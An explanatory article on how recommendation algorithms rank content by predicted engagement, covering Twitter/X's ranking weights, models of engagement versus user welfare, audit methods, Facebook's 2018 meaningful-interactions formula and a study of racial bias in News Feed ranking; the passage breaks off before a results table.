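# Recommendation algorithms as misaligned systems: how bias is measured and what the technical remedies achieve

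## What a recommender optimises and how bias in it is measured

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a large set. Recommenders pick the posts in a Facebook feed, the next video on YouTube or TikTok, the songs in a streaming playlist, the adverts around them, and the job candidates LinkedIn shows to recruiters. Most rank items by predicted engagement, meaning user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Companies can count these actions easily and immediately, but they cannot directly observe whether users were glad to have spent the time.

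Critics call a recommender misaligned when achieving its objective produces results that its users or society would not endorse. Misalignment differs from inaccuracy, which more data will usually reduce. When the objective is bad, more accurate predictions make the results worse.

### From candidates to a feed

The social network X, called Twitter until 2023, has published much of its ranking code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the version released in 2025 and describe how it builds the For You timeline when a user opens it. The software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers whose posts match the user's interests. Filters remove duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts the user has already seen. A machine-learning model then estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions on each remaining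 post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products. It then adjusts the total with multipliers. At the default settings, a reply written by someone the user does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score. Further filters can remove posts with labels such as spam or gore. Finally, a mixing step inserts adverts, account suggestions and other modules among the ranked posts.

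Meta describes Facebook's feed in much the same way, as a system that gathers new posts, collects thousands of signals about them, predicts what the user will find interesting, and puts the posts in order.

The heart of all this is one line of arithmetic, the ranking score:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the probability, predicted from data about past behaviour, that the user takes the first action (such as a like), and w₁ is the weight the company chooses for that action. The other terms follow the same pattern.

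Twitter published its weights in 2023, the first major platform to do so, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. A like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5, as the website *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* sets out, so one reply was worth 27 likes. A reply that the post's author then answered counted 75, or 150 likes. Social Media Today lists some of the others, among them 10 for clicking into a conversation and staying at least two minutes. (Anyone who looks these figures up may meet the claim that a reply was worth 27 *retweets*. It appears in NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* and is a slip: a retweet counted twice as much as a like.)

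To see what such a ratio does, take two posts and ignore every action except likes and replies. One is a photo of a friend's garden, with a like probability of 0.10 and a reply probability of 0.002. The other is a jibe about a politician, with 0.02 for each. Counting in likes:

- garden: 0.10 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.154
- jibe: 0.02 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.56

The jibe scores much higher than the garden post, although the user is five times as likely to like the garden post. If the predictions were the same but a reply were worth fewer than about 4.4 likes, the garden post would rank first. The sum has no term for the tone of a reply, so "lovely roses" counts the same as a string of insults.

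Some features of Twitter's 2023 formula limited how far it rewarded engagement. Narayanan noted that it gave a high weight to negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet", and that it apparently left out passive signals such as pausing over a post. Using those signals would reward posts that people cannot help looking at. Narayanan also warned against treating scores as a measure of reach. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four, but their audience might have grown less than twofold or more than fourfold, because each user's reactions affect what the system shows next.

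These numbers are now out of date. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a much larger release in August 2026 that included the current weighting parameters. The form of the calculation has lasted longer than any set of weights, and Facebook's 2018 points system for "meaningful" interactions used the same form.

### How engagement can part from welfare

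Users' behaviour can mislead a platform about what they want, even when the platform aims only to make them happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this in a mathematical model where the platform can observe only how long users stay. The result challenges the usual defence of ranking by engagement, which is revealed preference, the idea that what users do shows what they want.

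The model is based on the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who takes this as a request for more will refill the bowl, which may not be good for the guest, though refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. In the model, the guest has an impulsive part, "system 1", that reacts to the item at hand, and a reflective part, "system 2", that looks ahead. System 2's preferences count as the person's real ones.

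Content then has three properties. Its value, v, is the average benefit of an item to the reflective part. Its span, q, is the probability, after each item, that the reflective part still wants more. Its moreishness, p, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive part, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. A further quantity, W, is what the user could have gained by spending the time one item takes on something else.

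A session falls into two phases. While the reflective part is still interested, the user gains v − W per item, and this lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the user would like to leave but cannot until an item fails to hook the impulsive part, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Adding the phases gives:

- expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

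If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away altogether. Raising q and raising p both lengthen sessions, with opposite effects on the user. Some illustrative figures, with v = 1.5 and W = 1:

| Content | Span q | Moreishness p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Longer span | 0.867 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
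| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

A company that records only session length cannot tell the second row from the third. The last row describes a user who quits "cold turkey" after a period in which every metric was rising. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

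Several properties usually change together. Funnier videos, for example, may be both better and harder to stop watching. Suppose value rises by 0.8 for each unit of moreishness, from the same starting point. Some moreishness is then good for the user, whose net benefit peaks at 3.5 when p is 0.5 and sessions last six items. A platform that keeps pursuing longer sessions ends up with sessions of about eleven items and no net benefit to the user. Engagement is therefore a good guide to user benefit only until sessions reach six items.

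The model establishes only a possibility. It treats items as independent draws from an unchanging pool and leaves out how past consumption can change later appetite, as it does in addiction. Data are needed to determine how far along the curve any real feed sits.

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what it would take for users to train the algorithm themselves by ignoring what they would rather not see. In this model, a user's reflective part decides whether to engage with an item and the impulsive part decides for how long. Users commit to a pattern of engaging, and the algorithm responds with whatever maximises engagement. For example, a listener might want calm music for work but also love a singer whose songs are distracting. If the singer holds the listener for ten songs at a stretch and calm music for four, the algorithm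 gets more engagement by playing the singer unless the listener turns the singer down more than 60% of the time. Each time they do so, they give up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

Listeners can steer the algorithm if they plan further ahead than a critical horizon, which can be long. Otherwise, the algorithm steers them. Shirali finds that a button that does nothing except register an extra click shortens this horizon considerably, because the small, deliberately useless effort lets users signal strong disinterest without leaving the item.

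There is also field evidence of a gap between stated preferences, which people report when asked, and revealed preferences. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values. They then compared the posts in each person's For You feed with those in the Following feed, which draws on accounts the person follows. For You was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. The study does not show that users were worse off, since a person may have good reasons to read what opponents write.

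### Misaligned with what?

In these models only the user can lose, but many complaints about recommenders concern somebody else. A user may enjoy a false rumour about a neighbour, both in the moment and on reflection, while the neighbour suffers. A woman who is never shown an advert for a well-paid job loses the chance to click on it. Bias in recommendations also matters to the suppliers who compete on a platform. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023) argue in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms* that predicting preferences can itself create systematic biases in what a platform recommends.

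Calling a recommender misaligned requires specifying what it is misaligned with. A feed can serve the company's aims perfectly while failing its users, or match what users pick in the moment but not what they would pick after some thought. It can also please users on every count and still harm other people, in which case giving users more control over their feeds would not help those harmed.

Even if only the user matters, the field has not shown that giving users what they prefer justifies a recommender, according to Khosrowi and Beck (2026) in *Like It or Not*. Researchers commonly describe a recommender as estimating users' preferences and using the estimates to find items that are good for them. This description assumes a theory of welfare, that people are better off when they get what they prefer. For the theory to support an actual system, clicks must reveal users' preferences, and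 satisfying those preferences must make users better off. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, and that it relies on old economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

Feedback loops, in which recommendations shape behaviour that then becomes training data, make bias worse. If a system recommends one genre all day, the listener will play more of it, and the system's prediction comes true partly because of its own recommendations.

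The best reply is to stop relying on clicks but still rely on preferences. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, a paper on welfare economics in general, Fumagalli (2025) distinguishes between actual, informed and ideal preferences. Actual preferences are the ones people happen to have. Informed preferences are those they can form with accurate information and considered judgement. Ideal preferences are those they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. Fumagalli accepts that the critics' objections seriously weaken theories based on actual or ideal preferences, but defends theories based on informed ones.

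One objection that applies to Kleinberg and colleagues' reflective "system 2" is that no fully rational agent with tidy preferences exists inside a person. Fumagalli replies that the theory doesn't depend on such an agent, but requires preferences to meet conditions of information and consistency, whatever mental process produced them. The economists Bernheim and Rangel offer one way to identify these preferences. They count one option as better than another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. If choices change with a feature of the setting that has no bearing on welfare, their method doesn't rank the options, unless a demonstrable mistake explains the change. On a video service, autoplay would be an obvious feature to check.

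A more modest reply treats preferences as evidence of welfare rather than as what constitutes it. Fumagalli cites the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson for this view. It holds that preferences are reliable evidence if people aim at their own benefit and judge it well, conditions that someone on their phone at one in the morning may not meet.

An experiment gives the first reply some support. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) elicited subjects' preferences before involving any algorithm, then gave them choices with personalised recommendations. Subjects chose options of higher expected value when the algorithm optimised for their utility alone. Recommending by preference can therefore work when the preferences are measured independently of the algorithm.

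Anyone who uses this argument to defend feeds that rank by predicted clicks and replies concedes most of what Khosrowi and Beck want, because a weighted sum of predicted actions does not test whether a preference is informed. The remaining disagreement is over whether platforms could learn the informed preferences of millions of people at a tolerable cost, which philosophy will not settle. *From Engagement to Empowerment* (2026) proposes a different standard, the capability approach, based on what people are actually able to do and be.

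### Four outcomes and the choice of baseline

Bias in a recommender can mean several things, and each calls for its own measurement. Four outcomes cover most of the research:

- Which content the system amplifies. Amplification is how much more of a kind of content the ranked feed shows than a named baseline does. The usual baseline is the chronological feed: posts from followed accounts, newest first, with no predictive ranking.
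- Which users it serves worse. A music service may predict well for men and poorly for women, for instance because men supplied most of the listening data. The figure to report is the gap in recommendation quality between the groups.
- Which creators or candidates gain exposure, meaning the attention an item can expect from its position in a ranking. Researchers compare a group's exposure with its share of the pool or with its merit, and work on ranking job candidates has turned this into a formula.
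- Which groups see which opportunities, such as adverts for housing or jobs. Here the comparison is between the people who saw the advert and the people who could have seen it.

Recommenders can disadvantage a job-seeker in two of these ways at once, by ranking them low in a recruiter's list and by never showing them the job advert. Correcting the ranking does not change who sees the advert.

Every one of these figures compares the system with something, and the choice of that something can decide the answer. Imagine a platform with two parties, Red and Blue, and count posts per hundred:

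| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | All posts on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Blue | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Not political | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The same ranked feed could produce three different headlines, all correct. It amplifies Red by 50% relative to the chronological feed, but cuts Red by a quarter relative to everything on the platform. The chronological baseline also shows no unequal treatment of the parties, because Blue gains exactly 50% too. Both parties gain exposure that the gardeners and cat owners lose.

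A bias figure is almost useless unless its baseline is reported, and no baseline is neutral. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and it reflects whom the user follows, which the recommender sometimes suggested. The pool of all posts includes spam and posts in languages the user cannot read. For job adverts, researchers have to decide whether to compare the audience with everyone eligible for the job, everyone on the platform or everyone online that day.

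### Five ways to audit a recommender

An audit is a systematic test of what a system does, run by its owner or by outsiders. Outsiders can seldom see inside the system, so they usually feed it many inputs and draw conclusions from the outputs, as *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public algorithms, only eight of them about recommendation, and sorted them by five methods that Christian Sandvig and colleagues had named earlier.

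In a code audit, researchers obtain the program and read it. Of the five methods, only this one can directly reveal a mechanism, such as a multiplier for paying subscribers. It is less useful for measuring effects. Companies often leave the weights out of the code and keep the trained models private, and outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) adds that discrimination is rarely written into the code as an explicit rule and tends to emerge from what a model has learned. Code audits are also rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 audit studies, only one of which had inspected source code, and that study covered news apps.

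A direct scrape collects data through a platform's data interface or some other systematic query. It scales well and suits questions about outputs that are the same for everybody. It is of little use for studying a personalised feed, because the researcher sees what the query returns, not what the platform showed a particular person. It also depends on the platform continuing to allow access. Narayanan wrote that by the time of the 2023 code release, Twitter had almost entirely shut down the research that its data interface had allowed.

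Sock puppets are automated accounts that imitate users so that researchers can record what the system recommends to them. Researchers control what each account does, so if one of two identical accounts watches ten political videos and the other watches ten cookery videos, any consistent difference in their later recommendations comes from the viewing. Such an experiment is nearly impossible with real people. But scripts do not watch videos quite as people do, and *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* argues that without a benchmark against real users, researchers cannot know whether the effect exists outside the artificial setting. Language models may make puppets behave more like real users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) separates a puppet's attributes from its behaviour, so an auditor can change who the user appears to be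 without changing how the account acts.

Carrier puppets are fake users whose actions affect the real system and may affect the people who use it. An example would be a made-up job-seeker whose profile real recruiters see. Researchers can use them to study outcomes that passive puppets cannot reveal, including how people on the other side of a market respond. But carrier puppets also alter the system being studied and involve people who have not consented, and their results combine the effects of the algorithm's output with those of people's choices.

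In a crowdsourced audit, researchers hire end users to test the system. These users have genuine feeds with years of history behind them, so the method is the natural check on results from sock puppets. But researchers can't control the many ways in which participants differ, which makes it hard to isolate the cause when their feeds differ. People who sign up may also not resemble those who don't. Comparing two feeds within one person's account, as the Stanford-led team did with For You and Following, removes part of the problem because each participant serves as their own comparison.

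All five methods measure a system's output. Bandy excluded nine papers from the review because they studied how people experience or perceive an algorithm. Whether a ranked feed changes what its users feel or believe is a separate question, and the cleanest way to answer it is to randomly assign real people to different feeds, either with the platform's cooperation or with a browser extension that reorders the posts on the user's screen.

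## Facebook's 2018 formula for meaningful interactions

In January 2018 Facebook set a new target for its News Feed, a metric called meaningful social interactions (MSI). Outsiders know how the company calculated MSI, and what its staff came to dislike about it, because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021. Most of this section relies on reporters who read those documents and chose what to quote.

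### Two reasons for the change

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave well-being as the reason for the change. Research had suggested that interacting with other people was better for users than passively watching content, especially video. Zuckerberg expected the change to reduce time spent on Facebook. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the software would predict which posts each user would want to discuss with friends and rank those higher. It would also favour posts from friends and family over those from public pages. Mosseri warned publishers that their reach might drop, and that pages whose posts people seldom commented on could lose the most. He added that live videos got six times as many interactions as ordinary ones.

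According to the documents, a second reason for the change was that staff feared users would eventually leave. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's 2021 Wall Street Journal article, reports that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and that the posts people write themselves had been declining for years. Teams that studied the decline suspected that professional video was crowding out ordinary people's posts, but they never really worked out the cause.

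*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes an internal presentation from May 2018 called "Is Ranking Good?". The employee who wrote it argued that because a good ranking algorithm hides posts from boring friends, users see no downside to adding them. Users then end up with a list of near-strangers to whom they would rather not post anything personal. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. If the theory is right, no choice of ranking weights could do much about the decline in personal posts.

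The two motives could coexist because, as an employee pointed out in a training video, people will probably leave an app that is bad for them. They conflict when a post produces a lot of interaction but does nobody any good, and the new formula could do little to detect such posts.

### The points

Facebook put together the first version in just over a month at the end of 2017. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN story, gives the values for the first half of 2018:

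- a like: 1 point
- a reaction emoji, or a reshare with no added text: 5 points
- a "significant" comment, message or reshare: 30 points

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. "Congratulations, both!" falls short. "You are a complete and utter idiot" qualifies. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. (The two newspaper accounts differ on replies to event invitations: Metz has 15 points for an RSVP, Hagey and Horwitz 30.)

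The points were a yardstick for judging the feed as a whole. To raise the total, the software ranked posts by the interactions it predicted, using the kind of ranking score described earlier. Suppose 1,000 friends see each of two posts, one a photo of a puppy and the other a demand to ban cyclists from the high street, and suppose that friends' interactions count in full:

| | Points each | Puppy | Cyclists |
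|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| Reactions | 5 | 20 ("love") | 20 ("angry") |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 | 15 |
| Total points | | 260 | 570 |

The puppy post gets five times as many likes as the cyclist post but less than half the points. With these numbers, the cyclist post scores higher whenever a comment is worth more than about six likes. The closeness multipliers help a little. If the people quarrelling are strangers, the cyclist post drops to 171 points and scores lower than the puppy post. If they share a group, it keeps 285 points and still scores higher.

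Facebook based the weights, including the 30, on what users said they valued and on what kept them posting. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the kind of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. The company also ran experiments that showed some people extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts they would write. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the surveys apparently never asked about the content of the posts or comments.

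### What the researchers measured and what they heard

The change helped Facebook's business, at least for a while. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 that recorded a rise in time spent looking at the News Feed. These may be different metrics. The gains were also uneven. By April 2018 MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook was mixing more video back into the feed in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that pursuing MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

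Facebook's researchers surveyed users repeatedly during the summer of 2018, and many said their feeds had got worse. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful, and the content of those posts was more trustworthy. The researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares, though the published quotations give no rate. In November 2018 an analyst found that links to BuzzFeed drew more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The analyst then checked 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This is a correlation, and a contentious story might attract both clicks and negative comments without either causing the other.

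The most quoted findings are accounts that political parties and a publisher gave Facebook. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had shifted from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the algorithm. Nothing in the published extracts suggests that anyone counted the posts. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks earned the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook by email that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had collected 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while posts about self-care and animals struggled to get attention. Peretti could see BuzzFeed's own figures, but he also had a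 commercial reason to complain, because the company's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018.

All these complaints are about how one ranking formula compares with another, and none is an argument for abolishing ranking. In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reports that these users had a worse experience and that Facebook made more money.

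### Downstream MSI

Facebook's data scientists eventually focused on one part of the formula, which they called downstream MSI. It raised a post in a user's feed if the algorithm predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Suppose Ana shares a story and the algorithm ranks it for Ben's feed. The story gains points for the comments and reshares it might get from friends of Ben's friends, regardless of Ben's own interest in it.

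Early tests showed that weakening this component for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed to Zuckerberg that the company extend the change. By her account of the meeting, he was open to testing but "wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

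That condition was hard to meet because the proposal removed a component designed to increase MSI, so MSI was almost certain to fall. A company can reasonably refuse a fix whose drawbacks are too large. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, made this general point in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), his reply to the Journal's series. He denied that Facebook ignored inconvenient research, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking, and wrote that some of the ideas research produces carry trade-offs worse than the problem. But counting a fall in MSI as a drawback assumes that MSI measures something worth having, which was already in doubt.

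Facebook's internal note *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* sets out a further month-long trial in most of the countries the company considered most at risk of violence, excluding the United States. Three groups, each apparently 1% of users, would each get one change: a speed limit on fast-moving reshares, a demotion for posts at least two reshares deep, or the removal of downstream share predictions from all content. Another 1% would serve as the control. The team wanted to cover all content because the classifier that identified civic posts missed many of them in these countries. The team also thought that changing how posts spread was easier to defend than judging individual posts.

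In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Iyer, who worked for more than four years at Facebook on its effects on society, writes that the company eventually stopped optimising for comments and reshares on political posts and reduced their effect on all posts. It did so after finding that weaker engagement incentives led to fewer bullying reports and fewer views of misinformation and violent content.

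### The angry reaction

The angry emoji got more press coverage than downstream MSI. Facebook had counted each angry reaction as five likes since 2017, and Fortune (2021) summed up the reason anger spread as "Five is greater than one."

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, a rewrite of the Washington Post report behind much of the coverage, points out that "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" reactions each counted as five points, the same as "angry". The Cato Institute added that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so it contributed far more points overall. Both points are correct, and they show that Facebook did not single out anger for promotion. The weight could still do harm, because angry reactions cluster on particular posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that those posts were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and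 low-quality news.

Facebook reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction in stages. Techdirt reports that it fell to four likes in 2018, while Metz reports that all reactions still counted equally in December 2019 and that "angry" later counted as 1.5 likes. Both report that "angry" was cut to zero in late 2020, with "love" at two likes. A planning document from July 2020 shows that staff asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

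The company had also tried demoting bad posts after scoring them, but this worked poorly for the most viral ones. Some scores reached a billion, so a post could have its score halved and still appear at the top of the page. Changing the weight did more. Users then saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, with no loss of activity, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of the Post's reporting. The result is impressive if it holds, but Facebook planned other changes for around the same date, such as ignoring deleted and one-character comments, and the summary doesn't give the size of the effects.

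In the puppy example, the new emoji weights alone would have changed little. With comments still weighted at 30, the puppy post would score 200 and the cyclist post 470. Most of the cyclist post's advantage came from its comments, whose weight got far less press coverage than the emoji weights.

### Does ranking teach publishers what to post?

Facebook's main defence concerned its users. Its internal memo *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, from autumn 2021, argues that American polarisation began decades before social media, that polarisation has fallen in some countries where social media is popular, and that one platform's ranking change cannot explain it. It concedes that the 2018 change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle". This is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation in general, but much of what the company's researchers had reported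 was about the people writing the posts.

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary published in November by the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, Clementson (2026) argues in general terms that ranking rewards some messages and the people who post learn which messages spread. This gradually changes the supply of information available to everybody, even if no reader is persuaded of anything.

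If Clementson is right, studies of individual users can miss the effect. The experiments during the 2020 US election, which a later section covers, changed how Facebook selected and ordered posts for some users, but everyone's posts still came from a pool written for the usual ranking. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) followed two large panels of Americans and found that using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. It could have missed the effect too, because if publishers had made the whole pool worse, light users would also meet some of the results through friends and the news. Clementson's argument is therefore hard to refute, since it is compatible with almost any null result, and it needs evidence of its own.

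The formula led producers to make more divisive material only if ranking rewarded such material, producers noticed, and they then made more of it than they otherwise would have. The internal studies of reshares and negative comments support the first condition reasonably well. Testimony is the right kind of evidence for the second, and Peretti and the political parties had clearly noticed something.

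The evidence for the third is thin. The Polish estimate has no comparison group, and a party caught running attack adverts has an incentive to blame an algorithm. On the other hand, admitting to 80% negative posts is unflattering, and parties in several very different countries made the same complaint. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a count by the security firm Constella Intelligence, in which insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose 43% over 15 months. That period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the formula changed, and the clashes alone could account for many of the insults.

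A rival explanation is audience feedback to producers, which the political scientist Kevin Munger argues is by far the largest effect of social media. A party that posts an attack and gets a thousand approving reactions learns that attacks work, even under a chronological feed. Ranking would then strengthen that lesson, but it is unclear by how much.

A proper test would count the same parties' negative posts before and after January 2018 and compare them with what those parties published where the ranking change did not apply, such as in press releases. It could also check whether their posts became less negative after Facebook cut the weights. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) uses part of this design. It tracks reactions to posts by 40 news organisations around Facebook's algorithm changes, alongside posts by 21 other pages such as Walmart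 and the NFL, which helps distinguish a fall in reactions to news from a general fall. Because the study measures reactions, someone would still have to read the posts to find out whether their content changed.

### The objective since then

In 2019 Facebook began adding stated preferences to its ranking signals. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) describes asking people which posts they thought were worth their time and which friends they most wanted to hear from. Meta has since removed other safeguards. In January 2025 it told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*, so a viral hoax is now ranked on the same terms as a true story.

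Meta now describes its ranking in terms of what each user will find interesting. Its *Widely Viewed Content Report* for the first quarter of 2026 stresses that most of what people see is unique to them, and that even the most widely seen posts made up a small fraction of views in the United States. The report describes the results of ranking but doesn't specify how much a comment now counts relative to a like.

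Litigation has so far visibly changed the product but revealed less about the formula. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) notes that Meta, facing litigation from almost all of the state attorneys general, agreed to new features and settings for teenagers after years of saying that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them. The most detailed public figures for the formula's weights are still those in Haugen's documents, and the newest of those figures date from 2020.

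## Racial and religious bias in the ranking of friends' posts on Facebook

A feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement can also favour some friends over others. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) found that Facebook's News Feed ranked posts from friends of a user's own race above those from friends of other races, even when the user was equally keen to see both. They found the same pattern for religion in India, but no such gap in People You May Know, the Facebook feature that suggests new friends.

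The researchers attribute the gap in News Feed to haste. Psychologists have found that people show more prejudice in snap decisions than in considered ones. Facebook users scroll through posts quickly but think a little before befriending somebody, so a system trained on scrolling should pick up more prejudice than one trained on friend requests. If so, a platform could reduce bias by changing which behaviour it trains its software on. The audits give good evidence of the gap, but the evidence that haste causes it is weaker.

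### From hasty clicks to a biased ranking

In the model behind the study, every post has a utility, u, which is how much the user would want to see it on reflection. The probability of a click is a logistic function of that utility, reduced by a bias, b, if the post comes from the out-group:

- own-group post: 1 / (1 + e^(−u))
- out-group post: 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − b)))

The bias, b, is larger when people act fast. If an own-group post has a utility of 1, a user clicks it 73% of the time. The user clicks an equally good out-group post 71% of the time if b is 0.1, and 65% if b is 0.4. Software that treats clicks as preferences would therefore underestimate how much the user likes out-group posts.

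The formula works only for posts with a better than even chance of a click. If u is −1, the user clicks an own-group post 27% of the time and, with b at 0.4, an out-group post 35% of the time, so prejudice makes the user more likely to click out-group posts. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the utility of out-group posts would fix this without changing the rest of the argument.

Agan and colleagues predict that own-group posts will have the smallest advantage when a feed ranks by utility, a larger one when it ranks by deliberate clicks, and a still larger one when it ranks by hasty clicks. Ranking by *predicted* clicks should increase this advantage further, for purely statistical reasons.

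A user's reaction to a new post can't be observed in advance, so a recommender predicts it from the average reaction to similar posts. This spreads bias because when some users ignore some out-group posts, predicted engagement falls for every similar out-group post, including in the feeds of users who ignored none of them.

Averaging also magnifies bias. Click rates depend on many things the software cannot observe, such as whether a joke is funny, and in the raw data these outweigh a small difference between groups. Predictions average over these factors, so the group difference has more influence on the order. Suppose the click rate is one percentage point higher for own-group posts, with as much random variation as in the study's simulation. If the feed ranked posts by their true click rates, a random own-group post would rank above a random out-group post about 56% of the time. Ranking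 by predictions would raise this to 76%.

### Choosing films against the clock

The laboratory experiments directly tested the effect of haste. In the first, 981 Americans each chose four films from a list of up to 42 recommendations and received a link to watch one of them. The reviews were real, but the researchers randomly assigned them names that suggested the recommender's race and gender, so differences between the films could not explain a preference for one group. A recommendation counted as "own-group" if the recommender shared the participant's race or gender.

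The researchers gave some participants five minutes to make their choices, told them this was not much time and showed them a clock that counted down in milliseconds. They gave the others 15 minutes and told them this was plenty. A second experiment repeated the design with 753 white men. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed choices, and compared how the two ranked films for the same set of other participants.

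| Own-group advantage | Experiment 1, unrushed | Experiment 1, rushed | Experiment 2, unrushed | Experiment 2, rushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In people's choices (percentage points) | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| In the algorithm's ranking (slots) | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

In the first experiment, rushing participants widened the gap in choices by 2.1 points (standard error 1.0). Nearly all of the change came from rushed participants choosing fewer out-group recommendations. The unrushed gap is 1.4 points in the paper's text but 0.9 in its regression table.

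The choices in the second experiment do not support the theory. The gap was no larger under time pressure, and it was not statistically distinguishable from zero in either condition. The algorithm trained on rushed choices nevertheless favoured own-group recommendations more than the algorithm trained on unhurried choices did. The authors take this to show that an algorithm can display a bias too faint to detect in the choices it learned from. That is possible, but an algorithm also learns chance patterns in its sample, and another 753 men might have produced a different pair of algorithms. The laboratory evidence for the effect of haste therefore comes mostly from the first experiment.

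A third experiment tested how people choose from a biased list. All 757 participants, again white men, were rushed. The own-group advantage in their choices was under one point when the films appeared in random order and about four points when an algorithm trained on the earlier rushed choices ordered them. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty" because people are less likely to see out-group recommendations and less likely to choose the ones they see.

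### Sixty posts at a time

For the American audit, interviewers met 662 Facebook users on Zoom between March and October 2020 and watched them scroll through the first 60 unsponsored posts in their feeds. For each post by a person, users gave a rating from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), and the interviewer noted the poster's apparent race. Of these users, 436 also rated how familiar they were with each of 60 suggested friends. The Indian audit used the same method with just under 200 people, and its interviewers inferred religion from names. Both samples were young, and the American one was two-thirds women and about 40% Asian.

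The table shows how many slots higher own-group items ranked than out-group items with the same rating. The brackets contain 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

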